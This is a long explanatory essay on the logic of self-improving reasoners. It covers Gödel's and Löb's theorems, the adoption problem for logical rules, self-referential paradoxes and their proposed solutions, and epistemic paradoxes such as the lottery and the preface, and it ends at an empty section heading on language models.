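# Whether a General Intelligence Can Develop Its Own Reasoning, Handle Self-Reference and Choose How to Reason Under Limited Resources

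## What it would mean for a machine to develop its own reasoning

An artificial reasoner is a program that draws conclusions from information it already has. Examples include theorem provers, planning programs and language models that work through a mathematics problem in text. People decided in advance how nearly all of these programs get from one statement to the next, either by writing the rules of inference or by choosing the training procedure that produced the program's behavior. A general intelligence, meaning a system that can take on most kinds of intellectual work, would eventually face problems for which its makers supplied no good method.

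Can a machine develop methods of reasoning that nobody gave it? Can it reason about its own beliefs and proofs without contradiction? How should it choose a method when time and computation are limited? These questions are hard to separate, because a machine that revises its methods has to reason about them, which involves self-reference, and checking them takes time away from the problem it is trying to solve.

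### Proof, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms (sentences accepted without proof) and rules of inference (permitted steps from some sentences to others). A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A simple program can check a proof line by line without using the meanings of the sentences.

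In one toy system, every sentence has the form "n is even" or "n is not even", where n is a whole number from 0 upwards. The system has one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which allows "n + 2 is even" to be inferred from "n is even". The proof of "4 is even" has three lines, for 0, 2 and 4.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences. The toy system is sound, and it is consistent because it proves no negations at all. But a system can be consistent without being sound. If we add the axiom "3 is even" to the toy system, it proves that 5, 7 and every later odd number are even. It is then unsound but still consistent, because it still proves no negations. If we also add the axiom "1 is not even" and a rule from "n is not even" to "n + 2 is not even", the system becomes inconsistent, because it proves both "3 is even"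 and "3 is not even".

A machine that inspects its own reasoning can search its output for contradictions, but a false axiom may not produce one for a very long time, if ever.

### How arithmetic can describe its own sentences

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a way to use arithmetic to state facts about sentences. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The string "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which is encoded as the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 into primes recovers the string. Proofs get numbers in a similar way, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. "The sentence with number 90 has a proof" is therefore a claim about numbers, and a system with enough arithmetic can express it.

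Self-reference comes with this for free. The diagonal lemma states that for any property P such a system can express, there is a sentence G for which the system proves

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝),

where ⌜G⌝ is the number that encodes G. In effect, G is equivalent to "this sentence has property P". Let P be "has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof by calculation, and so prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. But then G is true, since it is equivalent to the claim that no such proof exists. The same lemma lies behind the liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") and behind Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

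Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, shows that every consistent formal system with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. The toy system also has gaps, since its original form settles nothing about 3, but a new axiom and a new rule for odd numbers close them. Gödel's gaps cannot be closed this way, because adding the missing sentence as an axiom creates a larger system with a missing sentence of its own. The second theorem shows that no system of the kind Gödel's first theorem covers can prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency.

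A related result about programs goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input or run forever.

These theorems rule out a machine that certifies all of its formal reasoning using that same reasoning. They also rule out a general test that sorts every candidate program, including every candidate replacement for the machine's own code. A machine can still add axioms and prove that many particular programs halt, and a stronger system can often prove the consistency of a weaker one.

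### Three grades of self-developed reasoning

"It developed its own way of reasoning" can describe achievements of very different size, and the toy system is enough to show them.

**Choosing among given methods.** Suppose a program can search for a proof of "1,001 is even" in two ways. It can work forward from the axiom "0 is even", using the rule that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, or backward from the goal, through 999, 997 and down to 1. The forward search runs forever without reaching the goal. The backward search reaches "1 is even", which is not an axiom and cannot be produced by the rule, so it stops and reports that no proof exists. A program that learns to prefer the backward search has improved its reasoning a lot, though its designers wrote both searches.

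**Building new procedures from given steps.** The program might find that fifty uses of the rule lead from n to n + 100, and store this as a single step. The proof of "1,000 is even" then takes ten steps from the axiom instead of five hundred. The program found this shortcut without anyone writing it, but everything it can prove with the shortcut was already provable, only more slowly. This grade still allows more than it seems to, since every piece of software is a combination of a fairly small stock of processor instructions.

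**Changing the axioms or rules of inference.** Adding the axiom and rule for odd numbers lets the system prove sentences that it could not prove before, however long the proof. So does adding the axiom "3 is even", and the original rules give the system no way to tell that the first change is an improvement and the second is harmful. A bad axiom is worse than a badly chosen search or a useless shortcut because it leads to false conclusions rather than just wasting time.

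Whether a machine has adopted new axioms or only gained a new procedure depends on the level at which it is described. A computer with a fixed set of instructions can run a theorem prover for any formal system, even one with absurd axioms. At the level of the processor, the prover is just another procedure built from those instructions. The machine's axioms have changed, in the sense that matters, once it starts to treat the new theorems as true and act on them.

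### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows what goes wrong when a reasoner tries to develop rules of inference without starting from any. Such a reasoner has only a willingness to accept true statements, including statements about which inferences are valid.

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, who offers him another race-course, one that people expect to finish in two or three steps though it has infinitely many, each longer than the last. It is a small argument from Euclid:

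- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and he asks Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. But accepting Z now depends on a further conditional, D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well and still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that logic would now force him to. The Tortoise replies that this is worth writing down too, so they add it as E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. It contains a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise estimates that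 there are several million more to come.

The Tortoise accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion, and accepting another premise would not change that. The same problem arises in the toy system if we replace its rule with the axiom "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". The system then has two axioms but cannot prove "2 is even", because a formal system without rules can prove only its axioms.

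### The adoption problem

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned Carroll's joke into an argument against the idea that people can choose their logic. He developed it in 1974, and the journal *Mind* published the text as Kripke (2024), *The Question of Logic*. He was arguing against Hilary Putnam's 1968 proposal to replace classical logic with a "quantum logic" that would fit quantum mechanics better. Kripke held that people cannot adopt a logic as they adopt a scientific theory, because formulating and evaluating any theory or formal system already requires logic.

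Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named the "adoption problem". *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Padró, 2024) defines adoption as first accepting a basic logical principle and then, because of accepting it, developing a practice of inferring by it. She argues that some principles cannot be adopted this way, because a person who doesn't already infer by them is unable to adopt them and one who does has no need to.

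The standard example is universal instantiation, the step from "all Fs are G" and "x is an F" to "x is a G". *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) retells Kripke's version. Someone who has never made such an inference believes that all ravens are black. There is a raven in a closed box, and she does not know whether it is black. A friend she trusts tells her a new principle, that all universal statements imply each of their instances. She believes it, but she still does not know whether the raven is black. To use the principle, she would have to reason that all universal statements imply their instances, that "all ravens are black" is a universal statement, and that it therefore implies its instances. She cannot do this, because that reasoning is itself a universal instantiation.

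Fairbank and Hlobil trace the trouble to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Rational adoption means starting to infer by a principle in virtue of having accepted it.
2. To do that, one must first reason from the principle as a premise, and then make the ordinary inference that depends on this.
3. For some fundamental principles, the first piece of reasoning already uses the principle.
4. People can rationally adopt any logical principle, fundamental ones included.

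Kripke and Padró give up the last. The argument is narrower than it may sound. As Fairbank and Hlobil note, its defenders need not deny that people learn to reason or that their logic changes over time, and the problem does not arise when someone drops a rule they already use. It concerns whether someone can gain a new rule merely by accepting a statement of it. Which rules count as fundamental is also disputed, but most lists include universal instantiation and modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q).

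### Quine and the revisability of logic

Kripke's argument also challenges W. V. O. Quine's broader view that logical laws belong to the same web of belief as physics and are ultimately tested against the same experience. In 1951 Quine compared changing a logical law to the shift from Ptolemy to Kepler. Yet in 1936 he had used a regress much like Carroll's against the idea that logic is true by convention. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) describe Kripke's argument as essentially an extension of that regress to the adoption of new rules.

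Michael Devitt and Jillian Rose Roberts defend a broadly Quinean position in *Changing Our Logic* (2023). They distinguish whether a person can rationally come to accept a new logical principle from whether she can then come to reason by it. They think the first is plainly possible, because logicians have been doing it since the ancient Greeks. They consider the second question harder, and grant Kripke part of his point. Believing that all ravens are black bears directly on what someone should expect of the next raven, but the principle of universal instantiation, held as one more belief, yields no prediction about ravens. The principle can make a difference only by changing how the person infers.

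Devitt and Roberts borrow Quine's image of a boat that sailors rebuild at sea, plank by plank, while standing on the rest, to explain how a reasoner can test one rule using the others. They admit that this may not work for the most basic rules. They also take seriously Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright's objection that if a reasoner uses its present system to conclude that the system is bad, the conclusion undermines the reasoning that led to it. As a partial answer, they suggest that a change is defensible if the old rule and the new rule both support it. A self-revising machine could use this standard, although a change that meets it may still be wrong, since two bad rules can support the same change.

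It is unsettled how much of Kripke's conclusion survives. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, argues that the problem does not make logic unrevisable. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think that Kripke's version rests on natural but resistible assumptions. They construct a different version, which they argue still prevents a significant class of basic principles from being freely adopted. Their version depends on how we understand logical words, because for some of them, any statement of how to reason with the word has to use the word.

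### Accepting a rule and following it

The reply most relevant to machines is that accepting a rule and following it are different states, with different causes. Devitt and Roberts compare an old mechanical calculator with a general-purpose computer. The calculator adds by an algorithm that is not stated anywhere in it; the gears simply work that way. The computer stores statements of rules in the program in its memory, but those rules have an effect only because the hardware embodies others that no program states. They think human inference is probably more like the calculator. Our ancestors drew conclusions about particular animals from general beliefs long before anyone formulated a principle for doing so, and they got the habit from evolution and unreflective learning.

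If following a rule is a skill, perhaps one can train it, as a high jumper trains a new technique from written instructions. Devitt and Roberts try this on Harry, Padró's character who lacks universal instantiation. Harry might tell himself: infer an instance from a universal statement you believe. But obeying that at random would fill his head with useless facts about arbitrary objects. He needs to do it when he wants to know something about a particular thing, so the instruction must read "whenever you are in such a situation, infer the instance". Applying a general, conditional instruction to the case at hand takes an inference very close to the one he is missing, and self-training fails. (Devitt had earlier thought that it worked. Roberts talked him out of it.)

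A coach can teach Harry to make an inference he does not learn to make on his own. She waits until Harry believes that all the animals in the movie talk, believes that Alex is an animal in the movie, and wants to know about Alex. Then she tells him to infer that Alex talks. Harry needs no conditional instruction because the coach picks the moment. After many such examples, he makes the inference without being told.

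Padró would not count this as adoption, because she requires Harry to infer by the principle solely because he accepts it, and she excludes training. Devitt and Roberts answer that on those terms nobody ever acquires a skill from a description, including chess and touch typing. Their reply seems right about skills, but it changes what counts as "rational", as Fairbank and Hlobil point out, more than it refutes the original argument.

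For machines, where a rule of inference came from matters more than whether the process that produced it counts as rational. Harry's coach can already recognise when to apply universal instantiation, so the competence existed in someone else before the lessons began. Evolution is the more telling case because no coach had the rule beforehand. New rules of inference can therefore arise where there were none, but they are produced by selection or training, not by a reasoner's assent to a sentence. Rewarding a language model for right answers is one of these processes.

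A programmable machine also has a place where a written rule takes effect, which Harry lacks. The machine starts inferring by universal instantiation once that rule is stored in the table its interpreter executes, whereas storing it among the machine's beliefs does nothing, just as with the raven. Someone must already have built the interpreter to match a pattern, substitute one expression for another and perform a step when its condition holds. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue similarly that people who speak a language and can draw any basic inferences already have the substitution and conditional reasoning needed to take up a new formal rule. So the third grade requires some built-in abilities, but quite few. The machine could even rewrite its interpreter later, though the old interpreter would have to run the rewriting.

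### Whether an agent should be able to revise its first logic

People discussing the design of artificial agents on forums have treated the same issue as an engineering choice about whether evidence should be able to convince an agent built with one logic that another logic describes the world better. One side would let the agent think in whatever logic is practical, but keep it from assuming that reality obeys the same rules. On this view, even an agent built on classical logic should be able to conclude that some contradictions are true if it ever encountered one. The other side finds this mostly unnecessary, because an expressive enough logic can encode many rival logics as hypotheses, and the agent would still need a logic in which to debate which one is right.

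They also differ over how to limit the damage from errors. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so one early mistake could make everything the agent believes unreliable. A paraconsistent logic, which blocks that inference, would let the agent isolate the fault and keep reasoning. The reply is that a well-designed agent would treat its theories as provisional and discard any theory that produced a contradiction. That seems adequate for errors in a theory about the world, but less clearly so for errors in the rules the agent uses to discard theories.

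The forum post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* considers a more radical option, in which rational agents hold no beliefs in expressive logics. A logical theory has endless consequences, and no computable assignment of probabilities can respect all of them, so any real agent gives some probability to impossible situations. An agent restricted to models it can fully compute might avoid this, though similar trouble could return whenever it adopted a new model. The post tentatively keeps logic anyway, largely because logic gives an agent a structure for reasoning about its own future reasoning.

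## Paradoxes that arise when a reasoner can speak of its own beliefs

An agent that plans its own future reasoning needs sentences about its own beliefs. An ideal agent uses classical logic, knows arithmetic, makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. If its language has a predicate for "is true" or "I know that", fairly modest assumptions about that predicate let the agent prove every sentence in its language, including 0 = 1.

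Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, describes a robot that moves toy blocks and keeps its model of the world as a list of formal sentences, such as "the black box is on the floor". An introspective robot also keeps sentences about the list, such as "my model contains 'the black box is on the floor'". Bolander argues that if the robot believes its introspection to be correct, it accepts, for every sentence S,

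T(⌜S⌝) ↔ S,

with T read as "my model contains". This goes a little fast. A robot can be right about which sentences are on its list even if some of them are false. To accept the formula for every S, it must believe that the list contains every truth and no falsehood.

When T means "is true", the formula seems harmless, since "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to imply all equivalences of this form, which logicians call schema T.

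### The liar and Curry's sentence

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". Writing ¬ for "not", the agent can reason as follows:

1. L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝) (diagonal lemma)
2. T(⌜L⌝) ↔ L (schema T)
3. T(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝) (from 1 and 2)

Line 3 is a contradiction, so an agent that uses classical logic can now prove anything. Tarski's theorem is the general result that any theory with enough arithmetic and every instance of schema T is inconsistent.

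Self-reference alone is not enough to create a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives two examples. "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction whether we call it true or false, and "This sentence contains four words" is false.

It is tempting to blame the word "not". But the logician Haskell Curry found a paradox that does without it. His sentence is "If this sentence is true, then F", where F can be anything, such as "Santa Claus exists". With → for "if ... then":

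1. C ↔ (T(⌜C⌝) → F) (diagonal lemma)
2. T(⌜C⌝) ↔ C (schema T)
3. T(⌜C⌝) → (T(⌜C⌝) → F) (from 1 and 2)
4. T(⌜C⌝) → F (from 3, because assuming something twice adds nothing to assuming it once)
5. C (from 1 and 4)
6. T(⌜C⌝) (from 2 and 5)
7. F (from 4 and 6)

The agent has now proved that Santa Claus exists without passing through a contradiction on the way.

### The knower

Perhaps the agent should claim less. Let K stand for "I know that", and assume two things about it. What is known is true, so K(⌜S⌝) → S for every S. And what is proved is known, so once the agent has proved S it may add K(⌜S⌝). Neither assumption implies that the agent knows every truth, so together they ask for much less than schema T. The logician Richard Montague showed in 1963 that they are still inconsistent with arithmetic. The proof, which Ghari (2014), in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics*, sets out,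 uses the sentence "I do not know this sentence":

1. D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝) (diagonal lemma)
2. K(⌜D⌝) → D (what is known is true)
3. K(⌜D⌝) → ¬K(⌜D⌝) (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬K(⌜D⌝) (from 3, because a claim that implies its own negation is false)
5. D (from 1 and 4)
6. K(⌜D⌝) (from 5, because what is proved is known)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Montague and David Kaplan had published an earlier version in 1960, which Ghari describes as the surprise test paradox with no days left. In that paradox, a teacher announces that a test will fall on a day the students cannot foresee. The students rule out the last possible day, then the day before it, and so on. With no days left, the announcement becomes "This statement is known to be false".

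The paradox can also be derived without the rule "what is proved is known", which might seem too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof in which the agent knows the theorems of arithmetic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and knows that what it knows is true. The proof first derives D, then repeats the derivation with "the agent knows that" in front of every line, which requires only that the agent can follow an argument about itself.

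### Löb's theorem

Replacing "true" by "provable" in Curry's sentence turns the paradox into a theorem. Let □S abbreviate "S has a proof in this system". Besides the diagonal lemma, the argument needs three conditions, which the standard systems of arithmetic meet:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- Distribution: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Positive introspection: the system proves □A → □□A.

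Suppose that the system proves □S → S for some particular sentence S.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → S) (diagonal lemma)
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → S)) (from 1, by necessitation)
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → S) (from 2, by distribution)
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □S) (from 3, by distribution)
5. □ψ → □□ψ (positive introspection)
6. □ψ → □S (from 4 and 5)
7. □ψ → S (from 6 and the supposition)
8. ψ (from 1 and 7)
9. □ψ (from 8, by necessitation)
10. S (from 7 and 9)

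If a system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. Martin Löb published this result in 1955 to answer Leon Henkin's question of whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. The result implies that "This sentence is provable" is provable, and therefore true if the system is sound, whereas nothing determines whether "This sentence is true" is true.

Curry's argument proves every sentence F because schema T holds for every sentence. Löb's argument proves only those S for which the system can prove □S → S, meaning that S is true if it is provable. If S is "0 = 1", then □S → S amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, and a system that proved it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem. An agent that trusted all its own proofs, by proving □S → S for every S, would prove everything. The Löbian obstacle for agents that build successors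 comes from the same fact.

Löb's argument also works when □ means "I believe that" instead of "provable", as long as belief meets the same three conditions. We can then add the assumption that the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. The agent can prove ¬(0 = 1), so it believes this, and it can therefore prove that it does not believe 0 = 1. It can then trivially prove "If I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", since the "if" part is false, and 0 = 1 follows by Löb's theorem. The argument never assumes that any of the agent's beliefs are true, so replacing knowledge with belief is not enough to avoid the paradox. Richmond Thomason obtained a similar result for ideal belief in 1980, as *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) recounts.

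### Sets, descriptions and an endless list

Bertrand Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it is not, which is a contradiction. The paradox refuted the natural assumption that for every property there is a set of all the things that have it.

Berry's paradox concerns descriptions of numbers. There are only finitely many phrases of under a hundred letters, so some whole numbers have no such description, and one of them is the smallest. But "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under a hundred letters picks out" has 64 letters, and it picks that number out.

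In 1985 Stephen Yablo constructed a paradox in which no sentence refers to itself, even indirectly. It is an infinite list of sentences, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each stating that all later ones are untrue. Suppose S₅ is true. Then S₆ and every sentence after it are untrue. But S₆ states only that the sentences after it are untrue, so S₆ is also true, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other sentence in the list, so none of them is true. But then all the sentences after S₀ are untrue, which makes S₀ true and gives another contradiction.

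Yablo thinks his list avoids self-reference, but Graham Priest disagrees. A finite reasoner cannot write out the whole list, so it has to express the list with one general formula, and the usual way to get that formula in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma. The contradiction also disappears if each sentence refers to only finitely many later ones. Even so, Yablo's list shows that an endless chain of references can produce a paradox without a loop, so a program that screened its own sentences only for loops would miss it.

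### Tarski's levels

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by splitting the language into levels. The lowest level has no truth predicate. The next has a predicate "true₁" that applies only to sentences of the lowest level, the one above that has "true₂", and so on. If an agent writes "this sentence is not true₁", the sentence belongs to the second level, so "true₁" does not apply to it and the agent cannot use line 2 of the liar argument. The hierarchy needs a lowest level because Yablo's paradox can reappear in one that descends forever.

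The drawback is that the agent must choose a level before it knows which statements it is referring to. *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) gives an example in which John Dean asserts that everything President Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, so each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet we can often tell whether each remark is true. If Dean has said even one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false. Dean's remark is then true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, and false otherwise. Two artificial agents that assess each other's reports would face the same difficulty.

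Kripke shows that nobody can find all the dangerous sentences by inspection, which is a problem for the less drastic remedy of keeping one truth predicate and forbidding only those sentences. Suppose that Jones's only remark about Watergate is "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false". Nixon has made ten assertions about it, five true and five false, and then adds "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true". If Jones is right, so is Nixon's new remark, and then only five of Nixon's eleven assertions are false, so Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, Nixon's new remark is false too, which makes six of the eleven false, so Jones is right. If six of the first ten had been false, Jones would be right and there would be no paradox. Whether a sentence is paradoxical can therefore depend on the facts as well as its form, so an agent that learns new facts could fall into a contradiction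 it had no way to foresee.

Some blanket restrictions work. Bolander reports that Donald Perlis and Solomon Feferman independently found that schema T produces no contradiction when it is restricted to sentences that never use the truth predicate inside a negation. But the agent then cannot apply the schema to "some of my conclusions are not true", the kind of sentence it would need when looking for its own mistakes.

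### Kripke's least fixed point

Kripke's own proposal keeps a single truth predicate but lets some sentences go without a truth value. The construction starts with a truth predicate that is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, the predicate applies to the sentences that came out true at the stage before, and fails to apply to those that came out false. A statement "P or Q" is true as soon as one side is true, even if the other has no value yet. Take three sentences:

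- A: "2 + 2 = 4" is true.
- B: A is true, or B is not true.
- L: L is not true.

| Stage | A | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 1 | true | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | true | true | undefined |
| 3 | true | true | undefined |

At stage 0, "2 + 2 = 4" is already true, because it does not mention truth. A becomes true at stage 1. B becomes true at stage 2, because its first half is now true. L never gets a value, because it would need to have one already. No sentence loses a value it has gained, so the values must eventually stop changing, though for the whole language this takes infinitely many stages. Kripke calls the result a fixed point. This is the least fixed point, because it assigns only the values that every fixed point assigns. "This sentence is true" stays undefined in it, although other fixed points make that sentence true or false.

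B refers to itself and contains a "not", yet it comes out true, so Bolander's summary of the theory, that no self-referential sentence receives a truth value, is too strong. The theory also gives Nixon's and Dean's remarks the truth values we would expect, which is a large advantage over fixed levels.

The strengthened liar, "This sentence is false or undefined", recreates the paradox. If it is true, then it is false or undefined, and if it is false or undefined, then it is true. Kripke's language avoids this contradiction only because it has no predicate for "undefined". An agent restricted to that language could not record that the liar sentence is undefined, although that conclusion would be its reason to stop working on the sentence. To record it, the agent needs a second language above the first, which reintroduces one of Tarski's levels.

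The agent also can no longer assume "P or not P" for every P, since "L or not L" is undefined. Nor can it compute the fixed point, because the fixed point contains every truth of arithmetic, and by Gödel's first theorem no program can list exactly those truths. It can instead use axioms and rules that hold in the fixed point.

### Paraconsistent logic

Priest holds instead that the liar sentence is both true and false. His logic LP has the same truth tables as Kripke's, but the third value means "both" instead of "undefined". LP is paraconsistent, so not every sentence follows from the contradiction about L.

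But LP also loses modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q. In LP, "if P then Q" is short for "not P, or Q". Let P be the liar sentence and Q be "0 = 1". Since P is both true and false, "not P" is at least true, and so is the conditional. P is also at least true, but Q is only false. An agent that reasons in LP therefore cannot use modus ponens in general, and little ordinary reasoning is possible without it.

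The obvious repair is to add a second kind of conditional that does obey modus ponens. Curry's sentence then becomes a threat, because its proof, unlike the liar's, never relies on a contradiction. If the new conditional also permits line 4, which merged two uses of the same assumption into one, the agent proves every F even though its logic is paraconsistent. Logicians have developed logics without that step, but mathematicians often use the same assumption more than once, so an agent without it would have to rework a great deal of ordinary mathematics.

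### Weaker assumptions about knowledge

The knower paradox requires both that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows this. The second assumption follows from the first if the agent knows everything it proves. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) restores consistency by keeping the first assumption and weakening the second, so that the agent does not know in full generality that what it knows is true. In *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, Dean argues against an unrestricted rule that what is proved is known, because he thinks it conceals an invalid principle about proofs.

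*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) has separate predicates for knowledge and truth, and uses both to state the general principle that knowledge requires truth. The knowledge predicate can then apply to every sentence, including sentences about knowledge, without making the theory inconsistent. By Tarski's theorem, the truth predicate still can't satisfy every instance of schema T.

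Most logicians took another option that Montague had pointed to. They treat "the agent knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, instead of a predicate that applies to the sentence's code number. The usual modal logics of knowledge, which are built this way, have no names for their own sentences and no diagonal lemma, so nobody can construct the knower sentence in them. Grim (1993) calls the standard view, that operators are safe and predicates are not, seriously incomplete. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, also argues that modal logics are no safer once they have self-reference.

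### Whether the standard logics fail for reflective agents

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024, preprint) claims that the most popular modal logics of knowledge and belief are unsuitable for any agent that can think about self-referential sentences. S5, the leading logic of knowledge, has necessitation and distribution for the knowledge operator K. It also has the axiom that what is known is true, and negative introspection, which means that if the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. KD45, the leading logic of belief, replaces the truth axiom with the weaker requirement that beliefs be consistent, and has both positive and negative introspection.

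S5 and KD45, as logicians usually state them, are both consistent. Deleting every K from S5 turns "if K A then A" into "if A then A", and negative introspection into "if not A then not A". The remaining axioms also become trivial truths, and the rules derive only trivial truths from trivial truths. So S5 cannot prove a contradiction, and deleting the belief operator shows the same for KD45.

Ahrenbach derives his contradiction by adding the sentence ψ from line 1 of Löb's proof, with K in place of □. S5 meets the conditions for Löb's theorem, because positive introspection follows from its other axioms. S5 also has "if K S then S" for every S, so the agent knows every S. The derivation is correct and agrees with Ghari's more general results, which show that adding liar-like fixed points to a modal logic with necessitation makes the logic inconsistent if it has the truth axiom, or the combination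 of distribution, consistent belief and positive introspection. Whether a reflective agent's language must contain such sentences remains an open question.

Ahrenbach argues that it must, because people understand sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and because logicians already put self-reference into these logics when they add common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Writing C for common knowledge, its defining equation is

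Cφ ↔ (φ and everyone knows Cφ).

This is circular but not liar-like, because Cφ on the right-hand side is neither under a "not" nor in the "if" part of a conditional. Changing Cφ from false to true therefore never changes the right-hand side from true to false, so a solution exists for the same reason that Kripke's fixed point does. If we delete the knowledge operators again and read Cφ as φ, the equation becomes "φ if and only if φ and φ", whereas the sentence from Löb's proof becomes "ψ if and only if not ψ" when S is false, which nothing satisfies. The modal μ-calculus, a standard logic of fixed points in computer science, allows equations like the one for common knowledge and excludes ones like the liar. S5 with common knowledge remains consistent, so Ahrenbach's appeal to common knowledge fails.

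His appeal to human understanding is stronger, but understanding a sentence does not show that it expresses something the agent could know. *Reasoning about proof and knowledge* (2017) develops a logic that contains S5 and can express the liar's equation, although no proposition satisfies it. An agent whose K is a predicate of code numbers can't use this solution, because the sentence can still be constructed using arithmetic.

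Ahrenbach offers two "Löb-safe" logics as replacements, both without introspection. The stronger one adds an axiom of "reasonable belief", by which an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker one requires only that the agent doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Löb's proof fails in both logics at line 5, which needs positive introspection. But both keep the truth axiom for K and the rule that what is proved is known, which are all the knower paradox needs. If we add "I do not know this sentence" to either logic, the six lines of Montague's argument remain valid. Ahrenbach's replacements therefore also fail by the standard he applies to S5.

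The repair works better for belief. If we set knowledge aside and keep only necessitation, distribution and consistency for belief, liar-like sentences don't lead to a contradiction. We can show this by building the agent's beliefs in stages, so that at each stage it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" then alternates between true and false. At every stage after the first, the agent's beliefs are consistent and include all their own consequences. The agent believes whatever it can prove from some stage onwards, so it can't prove a contradiction. Positive introspection fails, however, because whenever the agent believes "I do not believe this sentence", it also believes that it does not believe it.

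For a theorem-proving machine, "I know S" most naturally means that its prover has a proof of S. If the machine can reason about arithmetic, it can form self-referential sentences whether or not its designers want them, and by Löb's theorem a consistent machine cannot prove the truth axiom for every S. S5 includes that axiom, so it is unsuitable as the machine's theory of its own proofs. Game theorists can still use S5 to describe what ideally informed players know about the cards on a table.

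S5 can also express some limits on self-knowledge without contradiction. "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining" may be true, but I cannot know it. To know the whole sentence, I would have to know that it is raining, and the second half would then be false. G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences of this kind. In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) finds that every unknowable formula in single-agent S5 is a case of this phenomenon.

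### The lottery and the preface

A reasoner can hold inconsistent beliefs without any self-reference. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.99. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999, so the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose. It believes the same about every other ticket, but it also believes that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true. Henry Kyburg raised this problem in 1961.

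The agent's probabilities can be consistent, but a problem arises when it combines its beliefs. "Tickets 1 to 10 all lose" has a probability of 0.99 and just passes the threshold, but adding ticket 11 lowers the probability to 0.989. With all 1,000 tickets included, it is zero. Necessitation and distribution together make an agent believe everything that follows from its beliefs taken jointly. So in KD45, and in both of Ahrenbach's logics, an agent that believes each ticket will lose also believes that they all will, and cannot consistently believe that one will win.

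One response is that the odds alone do not justify believing that a ticket will lose. David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is harder to dismiss this way. The author of a history book has researched 1,000 claims, each with a 99.5 percent chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that the book contains no errors is about 0.7 percent, so she is justified in writing in the preface that it contains at least one. Her evidence supports each claim individually, and past experience with long books supports the preface. The preface is only about the main text, so it does not refer to itself.

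Raising the threshold for belief to 1 would remove both paradoxes, but the agent would then believe almost nothing about the world. If the threshold stays at 0.99 and the agent stops combining beliefs freely, it has to check how the risk of error adds up over an argument, because eleven premises with probability 0.999 each can lead to a conclusion with probability below 0.99. An agent that reasons with the probabilities themselves never has to decide whether 0.999 is high enough to count as belief, but it would also need probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove.

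## How language models answer questions about circular statements

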